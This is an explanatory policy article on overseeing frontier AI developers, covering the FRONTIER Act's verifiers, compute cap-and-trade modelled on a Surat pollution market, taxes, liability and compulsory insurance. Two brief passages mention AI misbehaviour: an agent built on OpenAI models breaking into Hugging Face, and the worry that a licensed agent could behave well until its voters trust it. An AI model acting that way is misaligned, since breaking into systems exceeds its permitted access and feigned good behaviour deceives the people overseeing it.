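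The rule still depends on someone discovering that the IVO missed something. The bill lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If a different IVO does this assessment, it would be a version of Gujarat's backchecks. But the department, unlike the researchers in Gujarat, could go for years without ordering one. A legal minimum, such as repeating one in every five assessments, would make the threat of a second assessment more believable. The second IVO would also need to be a firm that doesn't expect the first to check its work in turn.

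The severity of the penalty may also be a problem. If there are only two or three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave developers without a verifier. Officials may therefore be as reluctant to find that an IVO failed as Gujarat's regulator was to close a plant over a modest violation. Section 5 gives them no smaller penalty, because its fines apply to developers, not IVOs.

A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone killed, could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was only careless would owe the victims nothing. Some protection may be justified, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would enter the business on those terms. But this immunity would leave an IVO with little to lose except its licence.

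### Prospects in Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a September committee session on the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted to add rules on containing models after an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But bills were moving slowly, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

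After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The original would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but the text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits when a developer uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

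The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed must be reintroduced. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and President Trump can veto what passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the FRONTIER Act among the bills with an advantage under these rules because both parties support it.

### Voluntary audits for now

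Outside checks on American developers remain largely voluntary. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed with Trump in September. The accord relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, said that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

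A company that voluntarily invites an auditor in can also negotiate how much of the findings to publish. The FRONTIER Act would still let developers redact the public version of an IVO's report, but the Commerce Department and the Attorney General could read the full report and its supporting evidence on request, and the department could rule that a redaction was excessive.

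## Tradable permits, from factory smoke to AI compute

A verifier has to judge whether a model is safe, and experts can disagree about that. Counting the computing power, or *compute*, that a developer uses is much easier. Some proposals would therefore ration compute through *cap and trade*, in which the government issues a fixed number of permits for an activity and the holders can trade them. Governments have used this method against air pollution since the 1990s.

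### Why trading makes a cap cheaper

Suppose two plants each emit 8 tonnes of smoke, and the government wants to cut the total from 16 tonnes to 8. Plant A can cut its first tonne for $1, the second for $2, the third for $3, and so on. Plant B's costs are three times as high, at $3, $6, $9, and so on.

| | Plant A cuts | Plant B cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 4 tonnes for $10 | 4 tonnes for $30 | $40 |
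| Cuts after trading | 6 tonnes for $21 | 2 tonnes for $9 | $30 |

The government gives each plant 4 permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions. Plant A could cut two more tonnes for $11, and plant B would save $21 by cutting two fewer. If A sells B two permits at $6.50 each, A gains $2 and B gains $8. They stop there because cutting another tonne would cost A $7, while B would save only $6 by cutting one fewer. Total emissions are still 8 tonnes.

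A government that knew both plants' costs could order these cuts itself. But the costs are private information, and each plant would exaggerate them to get an easier target. In a permit market the government doesn't need to know them, because each plant compares the price of a permit with its own costs, and the plants that can cut cheaply do most of the cutting. The initial allocation affects how much each plant pays, but it doesn't change how much each one cuts. If A received all eight permits, it would sell six of them and the cuts would be the same.

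With only two plants, each could hold out for a better price, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some worthwhile trades would not happen. A market with hundreds of plants largely avoids this, because no single plant can move the price much.

The usual precedent is the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Congress created it in 1990, and power plants began trading in 1995. Emissions fell sharply, and permit prices fell in the early years. But cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal more attractive, and there was no comparable group of plants outside the market, so economists have had to estimate what would have happened without it.

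### The experiment in Surat

In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning plants to a market at random. They worked in Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people, with the state pollution board that had taken part in the Gujarat audit experiment. The board required 318 large plants, mostly coal-burning textile factories, to install instruments that continuously measure the smoke from their chimneys. The market covered 162 of these plants, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules, which limit how concentrated the smoke may be when an inspector visits.

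The board capped the market's emissions at 280 tonnes a month and later lowered the cap in steps to 170. Each permit covered one kilogram and expired after four to six weeks. Plants received 80% of the permits free, in proportion to the size of their boilers and heaters, and the board auctioned the rest. It kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees by promising to buy permits back at the lower price and to sell any number at the higher one. No plant could hold more than 1.5 times its free allocation or 3% of the cap, whichever was greater.

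Most plants had to leave a deposit of 200,000 rupees, from which the board took a fixed penalty of 200 rupees for every kilogram they emitted without a permit. If an instrument stopped sending data, the board filled the gap with a high estimate, so a plant could not save money by switching the instrument off. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg with permits for only 1,456 kg and had not paid its deposit. The board closed it for two weeks and charged it 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

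The experiment covered ten trading periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for the Covid lockdown. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the experiment, only 66% of them had met the old concentration limit, though the two figures measure compliance with different rules. The 99% includes extra permits the board gave to plants that were closed after the lockdown but had high estimates on record. Without those permits, the figure is 97%.

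Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, depending on how the researchers filled in missing readings. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the drop to better compliance, to an initial cap that proved stricter than the old rules, and to the board's decision to tighten the cap once low permit prices showed that cuts were cheap. Trading by itself doesn't explain the drop, because the cap determines total emissions. In an earlier trial of the instruments alone, plants that installed them polluted as much as before. The law did not let the board punish a plant based on the readings.

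Across the whole market, trading reduced the cost of running pollution controls by an estimated 11%, compared with reaching the same total emissions under the old rules. The researchers used the plants' 8,433 bids to estimate how much each plant would have to spend to cut another kilogram. In one example, two real plants emit 1,090 kg each, and a further cut would cost one about 6 rupees per kilogram and the other about 14. If they traded only with each other, the price would settle at 11.25 rupees per kilogram. The first plant would cut its emissions to 366 kg and sell 724 permits to the second, and together they would save 3,812 rupees.

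The instruments cost about $5,000 per plant each year, much more than the plants saved, so the case for the market rests on its health benefits. The researchers estimate that if the market covered all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel and cut their emissions by 30%, the longer lives would be worth at least 25 times the cost. The board brought the control plants into the market in September 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad a year later.

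### Cap and trade for AI companies

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a similar market for the compute that companies use to run AI models for their customers. In their model, a company that uses *x* units of compute has the utility

$$u(x)=-x^{-k}-ax$$

The first term represents the AI system's errors, which shrink as compute increases, and *k* affects how fast they shrink. The second is the cost of the compute, at *a* per unit. The company keeps adding compute until another unit reduces errors by no more than it costs, which happens at

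$$x^*=\left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

If *k* is 1 and *a* is 4, the company uses 0.5 units. If each unit also requires a permit that costs 5, using a unit costs the company 9, whether it buys the permit or gives up the chance to sell one it already has. Replacing 4 with 9 in the formula gives one third of a unit.

The company's free permits do not change how much compute it uses, but they determine whether it gains from the scheme. Its utility is −4 without the scheme and −6 + 5*F* with it, where *F* is the number of units its free permits cover, so it gains if *F* is above 0.4. Bornstein and Bedi present such gains as a benefit of their plan, but they fix the permit price in advance instead of deriving it from the cap. If every company were like this one and had free permits for 0.5 units, then at a price of 5 they would all want to sell and none would want to buy. The government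 would have to issue permits for only a third of a unit per company to keep the price at 5. Each company's utility would then be about −4.33, which is worse than having no scheme.

The plan also sets no fixed limit on total allowances. A company's free allowance is based on the number of operations it performs multiplied by a benchmark for the energy an efficient company needs per operation. If it doubles its operations, its later allowances double too. In Surat, the cap was 170 tonnes however much cloth the factories produced. The AI plan works more like an efficiency standard, which rewards companies that use less energy per operation but lets total use grow.

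Bornstein and Bedi's plan aims to reduce energy use and help small companies and academics compete. They leave out the compute used to train models because they fear capping it would harm research. A developer could therefore train a model capable of catastrophic harm without a permit.

A more ambitious plan uses permits to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries would cap their production of compute and robots, auction permits and let the buyers trade them. They write that the cap would limit economic growth to about one doubling a year, and that the auction proceeds would fund a "citizens' dividend", since few people would still have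 jobs.

The economic effect would be much like taxing compute and robots and paying everyone a basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a small group would still own the machines, but that permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before building anything.

### Licences decided by the people affected

The government could also ration compute without letting anyone trade it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent decide how much compute it gets. Those who want it to run contribute to an "authorise" fund, and those who want it stopped contribute to a "halt" fund. The scheme measures each side's strength with the quadratic funding formula, which adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 each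 have a strength of (5 × 2)², or 100, and outweigh one objector who gives 36, even though the supporters give only 20 in total.

The agent may start only if its supporters lead by a set margin, though a smaller lead is enough to keep it running. A larger lead releases more compute, up to a safety ceiling that is based on outside evaluations and that no contribution can raise. The decision is issued as a digitally signed licence, which the chip checks. When the licence expires or its compute runs out, the chip stops running the agent. The agent's operator also posts a bond, which is paid to objectors if an inquiry confirms that the agent harmed them. In return, the operator's liability is limited to the bond as long as it stays within the licence.

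Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, saying a market is inappropriate for it. A majority cannot reverse such harm by voting to halt the agent at the next round. The plan suits an agent that manages a town's electricity grid or a shared laboratory, where it is clear who is affected and what went wrong. It does not suit weapons or general-purpose chatbots.

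Even within this range, the plan leaves hard problems open. The main theorem, that broad support wins, assumes that everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge, so it leaves out the private information that mechanism design usually has to deal with. The plan also assumes there is a way to keep out fake voters. A chip can record how much compute an agent used, but people would have to decide whether the agent hurt anyone. The authors worry most that the agent could win over its own voters, for instance by behaving well until they trust it.

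### How compute differs from smoke

Compute suits a permit system well in one respect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that regulators can detect large installations, deny people access to chips and count operations, and that only a few companies make the most important equipment. Companies that rent out compute can also check how much a developer uses without seeing its confidential work, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

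But the danger from AI compute, unlike the damage from smoke, depends on how the total is divided. A kilogram of smoke does about the same harm whichever chimney in Surat it comes from, because it spreads much further than the 11 km that separate the average pair of plants. Trading can therefore move emissions around the city without making the air worse. Now suppose that ten AI developers each have permits for 10 units of compute, and that training a dangerous model takes 50 units. None of them can train it alone. If one buys permits for another 40 units, total compute stays the same but that developer can now train the model. Trading moves permits to whoever will pay most, which may well be the developer planning the largest training run. A cap on total compute would therefore need a separate limit on each training run, like the compute thresholds in some draft treaties.

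Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so compute permits would give a developer no credit for making its model safer. Chile's former market in smoke permits had a similar problem. It capped boiler capacity because regulators could not measure emissions well enough. Greenstone and colleagues note that plants got no credit for running filters or burning cleaner fuel, although these were the cheap ways to pollute less. The market eventually closed, after many plants had switched to natural gas and capacity had become an even worse guide to pollution. Compute permits could even discourage safety work, because testing a model takes compute too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want rules for counting compute that avoid penalising such work and leave less room for gaming.

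Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a cap of 100 units allows as much after three years as 800 units would today. A cap may even speed up algorithmic progress, because scarce permits make efficient algorithms more valuable. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of this effect of scarcity. American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek responded with methods that let it match the leading models of the time at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency gains are welcome if the cap is meant to save energy, but they are a serious problem if it is meant to limit what AI can do.

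The government could keep lowering the cap, as the board did in Surat. But the government would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and developers would learn that first. A developer that expected its discoveries to lead to a lower cap would have a reason to hide them, which is the ratchet effect again.

Large developers might also buy permits to keep rivals out. Suppose a permit is worth 10 to a new company, and that company's entry would reduce an established company's profit by 15. The established company gains by buying the permit for 11 and leaving it unused. Surat's short-lived permits and holding limits made this difficult, and almost every plant there had a small share of the market. A 3% holding limit would be hard to apply to AI, because a handful of developers use much of the compute.

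People could also evade a cap on data centres by using ordinary computers. Replacing a large data centre would take a sizeable share of the world's consumer chips, which would be hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would extend cap and trade to consumer chips, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both.

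### Prices or quantities

A government that wants companies to use less compute could tax it instead of capping it. If the government knew what compute was worth to companies, it could get the same result with a tax or a cap. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice matters when the government does not know this.

Suppose the government expects another unit of compute to be worth 24 − *x* to companies when they already use *x* units, but the true value is equally likely to be 4 higher or 4 lower. At 12 units, another unit has an expected value of 12 to companies and causes 12 of harm to other people. The government can issue 12 permits or set a tax of 12 per unit. With permits, companies use 12 units in either case. With the tax, they use 16 if compute is worth more than expected and 8 if it is worth less.

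| Harm from another unit | Ideal use if value is high / low | Average loss with 12 permits | Average loss with a tax of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 16 / 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Rises by 3 with each unit | 13 / 11 | 2 | 18 |

When each unit does the same harm, the tax makes companies pay exactly for the harm they do, so they choose the ideal amount. When harm rises steeply, the ideal amount hardly changes, and it is better to fix the quantity. In general, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

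$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2(\gamma-\beta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the government's error (16 here), γ is how fast the value of another unit falls as use grows (1 here), and β is how fast the harm rises (0 or 3). The tax is better when γ is larger than β.

Each extra unit of electricity that data centres use probably does about the same harm, which favours a tax. The risk of catastrophe could rise steeply once a developer has enough compute for a dangerous model, which favours a firm limit on each training run. Surat's market combined the two approaches. The board promised to sell unlimited permits at 100 rupees, so the cap became a tax whenever demand was high enough. That is sensible for smoke, but the same promise would let anyone with enough money exceed the limit on a dangerous training run.

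Better algorithms strengthen the case for a limit because they could make compute more valuable and more dangerous at the same time. Under a fixed tax, companies would then use more compute just when it had become riskier. Robert Stavins analysed this kind of link between benefits and harms in 1996 and found that it favours limits over taxes. But nobody knows at what point the danger from AI starts to rise steeply, so a government could easily set the limit too high or too low.

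### Taxes, subsidies and deposits

Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*), while bills like the FRONTIER Act normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A tax could also pay for AI regulators or compensate people who bear the costs of AI, such as residents whose electricity bills rise when data centres open nearby. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

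The effect depends on what the government taxes. A tax on electricity use encourages companies to save power, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to keep their demand steady. Utilities already meter electricity, but it is harder to tell how much of it goes to AI, and companies can move to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen add that taxation may not suit some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

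A compute tax is a poor way to raise money as AI replaces workers. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens instead, the short pieces of text that language models process and produce. When a better algorithm halves the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, a compute tax brings in half as much, although the AI does the same work. A token tax avoids that problem, but tokens are no better than compute as a measure of danger, since a few hundred could contain a cooking recipe or instructions for making a weapon.

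Some policies would make compute cheaper. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models subsidies for compute alongside measures to strengthen competition. Subsidies could give small companies the access that Bornstein and Bedi want for them, but would also tend to increase total compute use.

Bornstein and Bedi mention another option that ties payments to harm more directly. A developer would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. Unlike a compute permit, this would reward a developer for making its model safer. But the developer could lose no more than the deposit, however much damage the model did.

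## Liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers

Unlike a deposit, tort liability has no fixed ceiling. People harmed by a developer can sue for their whole loss, so the developer has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer can identify those precautions from its private information, so the government doesn't need to know what they are. However, a court can't collect more than the developer owns.

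### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and each year runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $0.2 billion a year would halve the risk, saving society $0.5 billion a year on average. But the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for harm beyond its $10 billion in assets. The precaution would save it only $0.05 billion a year on average, so the developer does not take it.

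| Average cost, $ billion a year | No precaution | With precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| To the developer, uninsured | 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| To the developer, fully insured at a premium based on its risk | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| To the developer, fully insured at a fixed premium | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 |

If an insurer covers the full $100 billion and charges the expected loss, the precaution cuts the premium by $0.5 billion, so the developer takes the precaution. But the developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $0.70 billion a year instead of $0.10 billion, mostly for the benefit of its possible victims. The government would have to make insurance compulsory.

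Insurance can also weaken the developer's incentive to take care, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges $1 billion either way. The developer then gains nothing by taking the precaution, whereas without insurance it would gain $0.05 billion.

The policy must also cover more than $30 billion for the developer to take the precaution. If it covers only $20 billion, the precaution saves the developer $0.10 billion in premiums and $0.05 billion in its own expected losses, which together are less than the precaution costs.

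The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets also make care cheaper, since a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. For rare disasters this discount is tiny, about $1 million a year in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care with the environment. One of the studies it cites, by Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling, suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

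The example assumes *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American law mostly requires victims to prove negligence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls this requirement and the tight limits on punitive damages the law's two main shortcomings. In an essay for Noema, he argues that the law should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as it does to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite.

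Insurance cannot replace liability. A liability insurer pays only what its client owes, so it has nothing to pay if the client cannot be held liable, however dangerous the client is. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) raise this objection to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance alone would lead AI companies to bear the costs they cause. A law that shielded certified developers from lawsuits would therefore remove their insurers' reason to check on them.

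### What insurers can correct

Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it only if firms have poor incentives to begin with and the insurer has the means and the motive to improve them. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness is not the main problem at the largest developers. The most cover that any one company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Even a company that can pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a larger disaster, such as one causing a $1 trillion loss,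 but no insurer sells that much cover.

Trout gives more weight to other problems, including the race between developers. Customers punish a developer whose chatbot makes frequent mistakes, but they give it little reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers. Start-ups in particular may fear falling behind more than they fear a lawsuit that may never come.

Safety research is also expensive, and rivals can copy much of it, so each developer has less reason to fund it. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability cannot solve this problem. An insurer might be able to solve it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, draws an analogy with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, so an insurer that covers the whole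 neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would save on claims from all of them if its research made AI safer.

Developers also share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and an AI disaster could likewise hurt developers that had been careful. Each developer would like the others to pay for preventing such a disaster.

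The last problem is overconfidence. People often treat very small risks as zero, especially in young companies that have never seen a disaster. The developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of a sealed-bid auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize's value. Insurers have more reason to think about rare losses. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

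To limit moral hazard, insurers can leave part of each loss with the client, inspect its work, require certain safeguards before covering it, or reject claims if it breaks the terms. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for disasters such as large oil spills seems to have reduced harm.

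### A narrow mandate

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | A wide range of harms, many of them small | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
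| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| May a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary? | Yes | No |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for the new business, charge too little and learn what the risks were only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, known as *captives*, which are not independent of the company they insure.

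The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because insurers might refuse to sell the cover. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that hardly any would go much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they don't, Trout wants the government to force insurance companies to share the risk through a *joint underwriting association*, which would charge more.

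A mutual insurer returns its surplus to its members, can borrow their engineers, and gives each member a reason to watch the others. Mutuals account for most of the known cases in which insurers made an industry safer. But their members are also guards watching one another in a circle, as Hurwicz described, and developers that all want to move fast could agree to be lenient with each other. Trout would partly guard against this by requiring the insurer to have a high financial rating, so that it could not set premiums too low for long.

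Under negligence law, an insurer that covered the whole industry would also have an incentive to keep the industry's standards low. Courts judge carelessness partly by comparing a company with its industry, so lower standards could hold down claims. Strict liability removes this incentive.

The minimum cover of $2 billion is small compared with the harm at issue. For the developer with $10 billion in assets, it would raise the private value of the precaution only from $0.05 billion to $0.06 billion. The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections, conditions and research.

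Other plans also give those tasks to licensed verifiers, but the AI Frontiers essay stresses that an insurer has its own capital at stake. Suppose a developer has a 3% yearly risk of a $1 billion claim and wants it treated as 1%. A verifier could agree, collect its fee and hope that nothing happened. An insurer that agreed would charge $10 million a year for a policy that costs it an average of $30 million a year. But the insurer's staff may not bear that loss, because underwriters can win business now by charging too little and leave the claims to their successors.

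### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to do little for AI safety because they did little for computer security. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies report thefts of personal data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began to sell cover for them. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to grow this market. The department hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked from the claims they received, and offer discounts to companies that used those defences.

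Most insurers instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They asked about its defences in long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and still have some old accounts without it. Most insurers lacked the expertise to check properly. Past claims were also a poor guide because attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers and led them to raise premiums sharply.

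Insurers sometimes hindered security. After a break-in, some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a record of the client's mistakes could help people who sued it.

Schwarcz and Wolff think an AI system is even harder to assess. If so, safety work will not lower developers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

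Trout replies that crude premiums still do some good. A fixed premium per user gives a developer no reason to make its model safer, but it does give it a reason to release the model less widely, which helps if competition has led developers to release too much. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on a few defences that every client must have, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard.

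Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims were only 32.4% of premiums. Trout blames the later losses on the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can stay solvent with crude pricing. Premiums were high enough to cover claims partly because insurers excluded many catastrophes, and insurers could have profited even if their clients became no more secure.

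Both sides want companies to disclose more, so that they gain more from fixing a fault than from hiding it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law does not focus on liability, unlike SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier.

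### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main model is nuclear power. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would be liable for an accident, made insurance compulsory and had the government cover losses beyond the private limit. Insurers formed a joint underwriting association, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the policies.

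At first, insurers covered $60 million per nuclear reactor and the government covered up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress made operators insure one another, which gradually replaced the government's share. By 2024 each site carried $500 million of insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, every operator would owe up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion.

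American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers more dangerous. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government estimate then was once in 20,000 years. A study of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, so the premiums may have partly reflected that extra charge rather than a better estimate of the danger.

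The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless happened at an insured plant, four years after Congress had made operators responsible for each other's accidents. The operators began to police one another only after the accident. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant's owner fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

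Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, while each plant produces more energy. Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the federal regulator could also revoke a plant's licence, and the accident had frightened the whole industry. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout hopes that AI developers, unlike the nuclear operators, will form a mutual before a disaster.

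Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

### What insurers cover in 2026

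Many business policies cover AI today only because insurers wrote them before the technology spread and did not exclude it. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to do so.

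A few specialists sell AI cover, but their maximum is only $25 million to $50 million per client. Google has arranged with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI cover through its cloud service, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such deals as still an exception. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. These sums concern ordinary lawsuits. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

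Insurers hold back partly because they can't see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* attributes this to the lack of independent model evaluations. Insurers also hold back because so many companies rely on the same few models. Normally, when one client has a bad year, most others don't, but a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

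CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed verifiers whose findings insurers could use, and a federal backstop for catastrophes, modelled on the Price–Anderson Act. It sees verifiers and insurers as dependent on each other. But CSIS mainly wants to stop a lack of insurance from slowing the use of AI, while Trout and Weil want developers to take more care. A backstop that charged developers nothing would support the use of AI but weaken developers' incentive to take care.

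Policymakers have retreated from liability, which gives developers less reason to buy insurance. Besides Newsom's veto in California, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

### Harm beyond any insurer

Even a willing insurance industry could not cover the worst cases.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover | 0.3 |
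| Minimum cover under Trout's narrow mandate | 2 |
| Money available after an American nuclear accident | about 16 |
| Most cover that one company can buy | about 20 |
| Capital of all American property and casualty insurers beyond what they expect to owe | about 1,100 |
| Estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States | about 16,000 |

An AI-assisted pandemic as costly as Covid would therefore cost more than fourteen times that capital, which also has to back policies on homes, cars and businesses.

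*Catastrophe bonds* could bring in money from other investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, describes bonds in which investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them a regular return. If a disaster meets the conditions written into the bond, the investors lose that money. They can't default because the money is already in the fund. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence, but somebody would have to define the disaster in advance.

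The government could also act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that anyone who develops a model above a set training threshold pay the government a premium based on the risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous development. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is human extinction, but developers would still have a reason to reduce the risk because they would pay the premium before any harm occurred.

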